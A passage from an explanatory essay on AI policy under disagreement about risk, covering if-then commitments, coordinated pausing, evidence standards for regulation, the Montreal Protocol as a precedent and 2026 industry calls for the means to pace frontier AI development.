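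This commitment burdens developers less than the restriction in the worked example, because a developer that prepares its safeguards early may never have to pause. Karnofsky thinks it could appeal to people who disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon would expect real safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away would expect the commitment to require little more than tests.

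The tests are difficult to design. The most direct one, seeing whether novices could use the model to build and release a weapon, would be irresponsible to run. Researchers could instead ask people to perform similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substance, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably not dangerous, but one that passes might not be dangerous either. Karnofsky therefore suggests requiring the safeguards once a model seems to be getting close to the capability.

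In a follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve such preparation. He acknowledges that tests can probably never rule a capability out completely, so people who think the danger is huge and imminent may find the approach too lax. The approach also doesn't suit harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single test result marks when they become serious.

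*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and other developers would learn of the result and pause too. Developers would then act on the same warning, though the others would still have to believe the result and keep their commitment to pause.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

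People can also support the same measure without waiting for a sign or agreeing about why they want it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) explains that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on the result of a particular court case and on a fairly narrow reason for it.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply this idea to AI. They want researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who worry about much more advanced systems. They think such agreements suit cases where people must act soon and cannot settle their deeper disagreement in time. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. For AI, they suggest rules on disinformation and military uses, among others.

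The same approach could help people who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. The table gives some possible examples.

| Measure | Why a worried person might want it | Why a sceptic might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | A thief might remove the safeguards from a dangerous system | Foreign rivals could steal trade secrets |
| Reporting serious incidents | Small failures may warn of larger ones | Customers need to know which products are unreliable |
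| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | An AI system could help someone make a pandemic virus | Someone could misuse the DNA without any help from AI |

Suppose a security rule costs $500 million, prevents $800 million of ordinary theft and cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by a tenth. A sceptic who puts that chance at 0.1% expects a benefit of $810 million, and a worried person who puts it at 10% expects $1.8 billion, so both support the rule. But if companies improved their own security until the rule prevented only $300 million of theft, the sceptic's expected benefit would fall to $310 million and the worried person's to $1.3 billion. The sceptic would then want to repeal the rule, while the worried person would still want to keep it.

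Stix and Maas warn that agreements of this kind can be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons may not know when their alliance will end. An early agreement can also cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. And people may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", which each of them interprets differently. The general call for human control of AI that followed the November summit between Trump and Xi has this weakness. A precise rule is more useful but harder to agree on.

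### Whether to act before the evidence is in

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while the evidence is incomplete, because AI improves quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

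Some researchers put more weight on the danger of acting early. In a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require the evidence for the risks to meet a high standard before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, the industry funds much of the research, and harms that are easy to measure get more attention. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even with a 10 percent chance of disaster on each flight, a shuttle would have a 39 percent chance of surviving nine in a row.

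They also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the article did not originally disclose these ties. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but not a process rule, because many process rules produce the missing evidence.

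They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, paying for independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, and the United States only one, a government AI institute. California has since required safety plans and incident reports from large developers.

Process rules also change what companies write down. Lawyers often advise engineers not to record a product's dangers, because a court might later use the record against the company. If the law requires a written risk assessment, omitting a danger also puts the company at legal risk, and a company that has recorded a danger has more reason to fix it.

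Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 relied on a model's size and cost is also weaker against a process rule, such as a registration requirement. If a size limit covers a harmless model, a ban would keep a useful product from the public, while registration would only create some paperwork.

A sceptic might still object that the paperwork will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. This answer should satisfy a sceptic who trusts policymakers to read the evidence fairly, but not one who expects them to panic over a single alarming test result.

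The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric implies. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting and a registry, although they didn't say what regulators should do about either. The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should make society more resilient, so that it can absorb and recover from whatever goes wrong. For example, they would rather strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would make society more fragile.

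People who disagree about AI risk can all support resilience measures, because good backups make a hospital safer whether the attacker is a person or an AI system. Karnofsky notes that tighter control of DNA synthesis might prevent an attack even if an AI system could give expert advice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. But resilience can't help humanity recover from extinction, so someone who thinks an AI system could seize control within a few years will agree that backups are useful and still want to stop the system from being built.

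### How the ozone treaty began

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can start restricting something before scientists have settled how dangerous it is. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, though nobody had yet detected any such damage.

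In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers still disagreed about whether chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had caused that loss.

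The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also scheduled regular scientific reviews and made the limits easy to tighten. In 1988 a major review attributed the Antarctic ozone losses to CFCs. The members agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

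A doubtful government could accept the protocol's first step, knowing that a complete ban would need another decision. The protocol was not strictly a conditional policy, because nobody specified in advance which finding would lead to tighter limits.

The Montreal Protocol also gave countries a reason to join that did not depend on their view of the science. Members had to stop importing CFCs, and later some products containing them, from countries that had not joined. A similar penalty could help countries that disagree about AI risk cooperate. In the earlier game between countries A and B, a country that put the chance of disaster at 2 percent gained 27.4 by breaking a joint pause. If exclusion from trade reduced its payoff by more than that, it would keep the pause even if its risk estimate stayed at 2 percent.

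In trade, advanced chips are probably the closest equivalent to CFCs, since only a few companies can make them. But a country that already had enough chips would lose less by being excluded from that trade, and it could sell AI services over the internet.

CFCs were also easier to give up. Manufacturers could develop and sell substitutes, whereas a company that stops developing advanced AI may have nothing comparable to sell. Even a partial cut in CFCs reduced the damage from the start, but slowing AI by half might only postpone a catastrophe unless people used the extra time to make the technology safer.

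### Asking for the means to slow down

In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow it down yet. The first signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

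Frontier AI developers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They explained that society may need "the option to buy time", as quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause.

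The US government could already slow down individual companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But slowing down one company lets its rivals catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI developers that they may soon need to slow down, and that any laboratory that did so alone would lose too much ground to its rivals.

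People with very different estimates of the danger could easily sign the frontier lab employees' open letter. Someone who put the danger at 1 percent could reasonably want the ability to slow AI development without expecting to use it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi strongly endorses the request and describes it as preparation for future coordination. He also takes it as a sign that many employees are terrified of what automated AI research will bring. Some of them surely are, but the request doesn't show how many.

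A sceptic might still refuse to give the government the means to impose a restriction, for fear that it would use them too soon. In the worked example, the conditional policy is worth $24 million to the sceptic, while an unnecessary restriction costs almost $1 billion. The sceptic is therefore better off refusing if they think there is more than about a 2.5 percent chance that the government will impose the restriction without waiting for the sign.

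In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that politics was too slow and compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called at the same time for binding audits of the most advanced models.

His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

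A sceptic could accept the evaluators more easily than the other steps, because they produce evidence and don't slow anything down by themselves. Coordination between companies is more difficult, because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law unless the government allows it, and the companies already in front might use the agreement to protect their lead.

According to Fudan University, an Anthropic report proposed a pause with several conditions. Leading laboratories in different countries would have to stop together, and others would have to be able to verify that they had. A laboratory that stopped alone would achieve much less, according to the report.

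### Whether anyone would keep the promise

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first if-then commitments, required the company to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

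Anthropic may have concluded, as it argued in its report, that stopping alone would not make anyone safer. Or it may have been willing to promise a pause only while one seemed unlikely. We can't tell which from the revision, because either would give a company reason to make the same change.

In 2024, Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a developer if a rival without such a commitment came close to building a more capable model. This makes it easier for developers to commit, but they can also abandon the commitment more easily, especially if the developer itself judges how close the rival is. If five developers each have a 90 percent chance of honouring a joint pause, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five honour it is only 59 percent. If even one continues development, that could release the others.

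The worried person in the worked example needs much more confidence than that. Restricting now is worth $4 billion to them, and the conditional policy is worth $4.39 billion if everyone is certain to carry it out. They should prefer to restrict now if they think there is more than about a 9 percent chance that the restriction will not be imposed after the sign appears. Each broken pledge therefore gives worried people a reason to demand a moratorium instead of a conditional pause.

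Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thought the commitments would eventually need support from regulation and outside auditors. A law is harder to abandon than a company policy, but Congress could still repeal it or refuse to fund the people who run the tests.

The details of the law could address both people's fears. If an independent body ran the tests and the restriction began automatically when a model failed them, the worried person would not have to rely on a company's own tests or a new vote in Congress. If the government could not impose the restriction without a failed test, and it expired after a year unless Congress renewed it, the sceptic would have less reason to fear an early or permanent ban.
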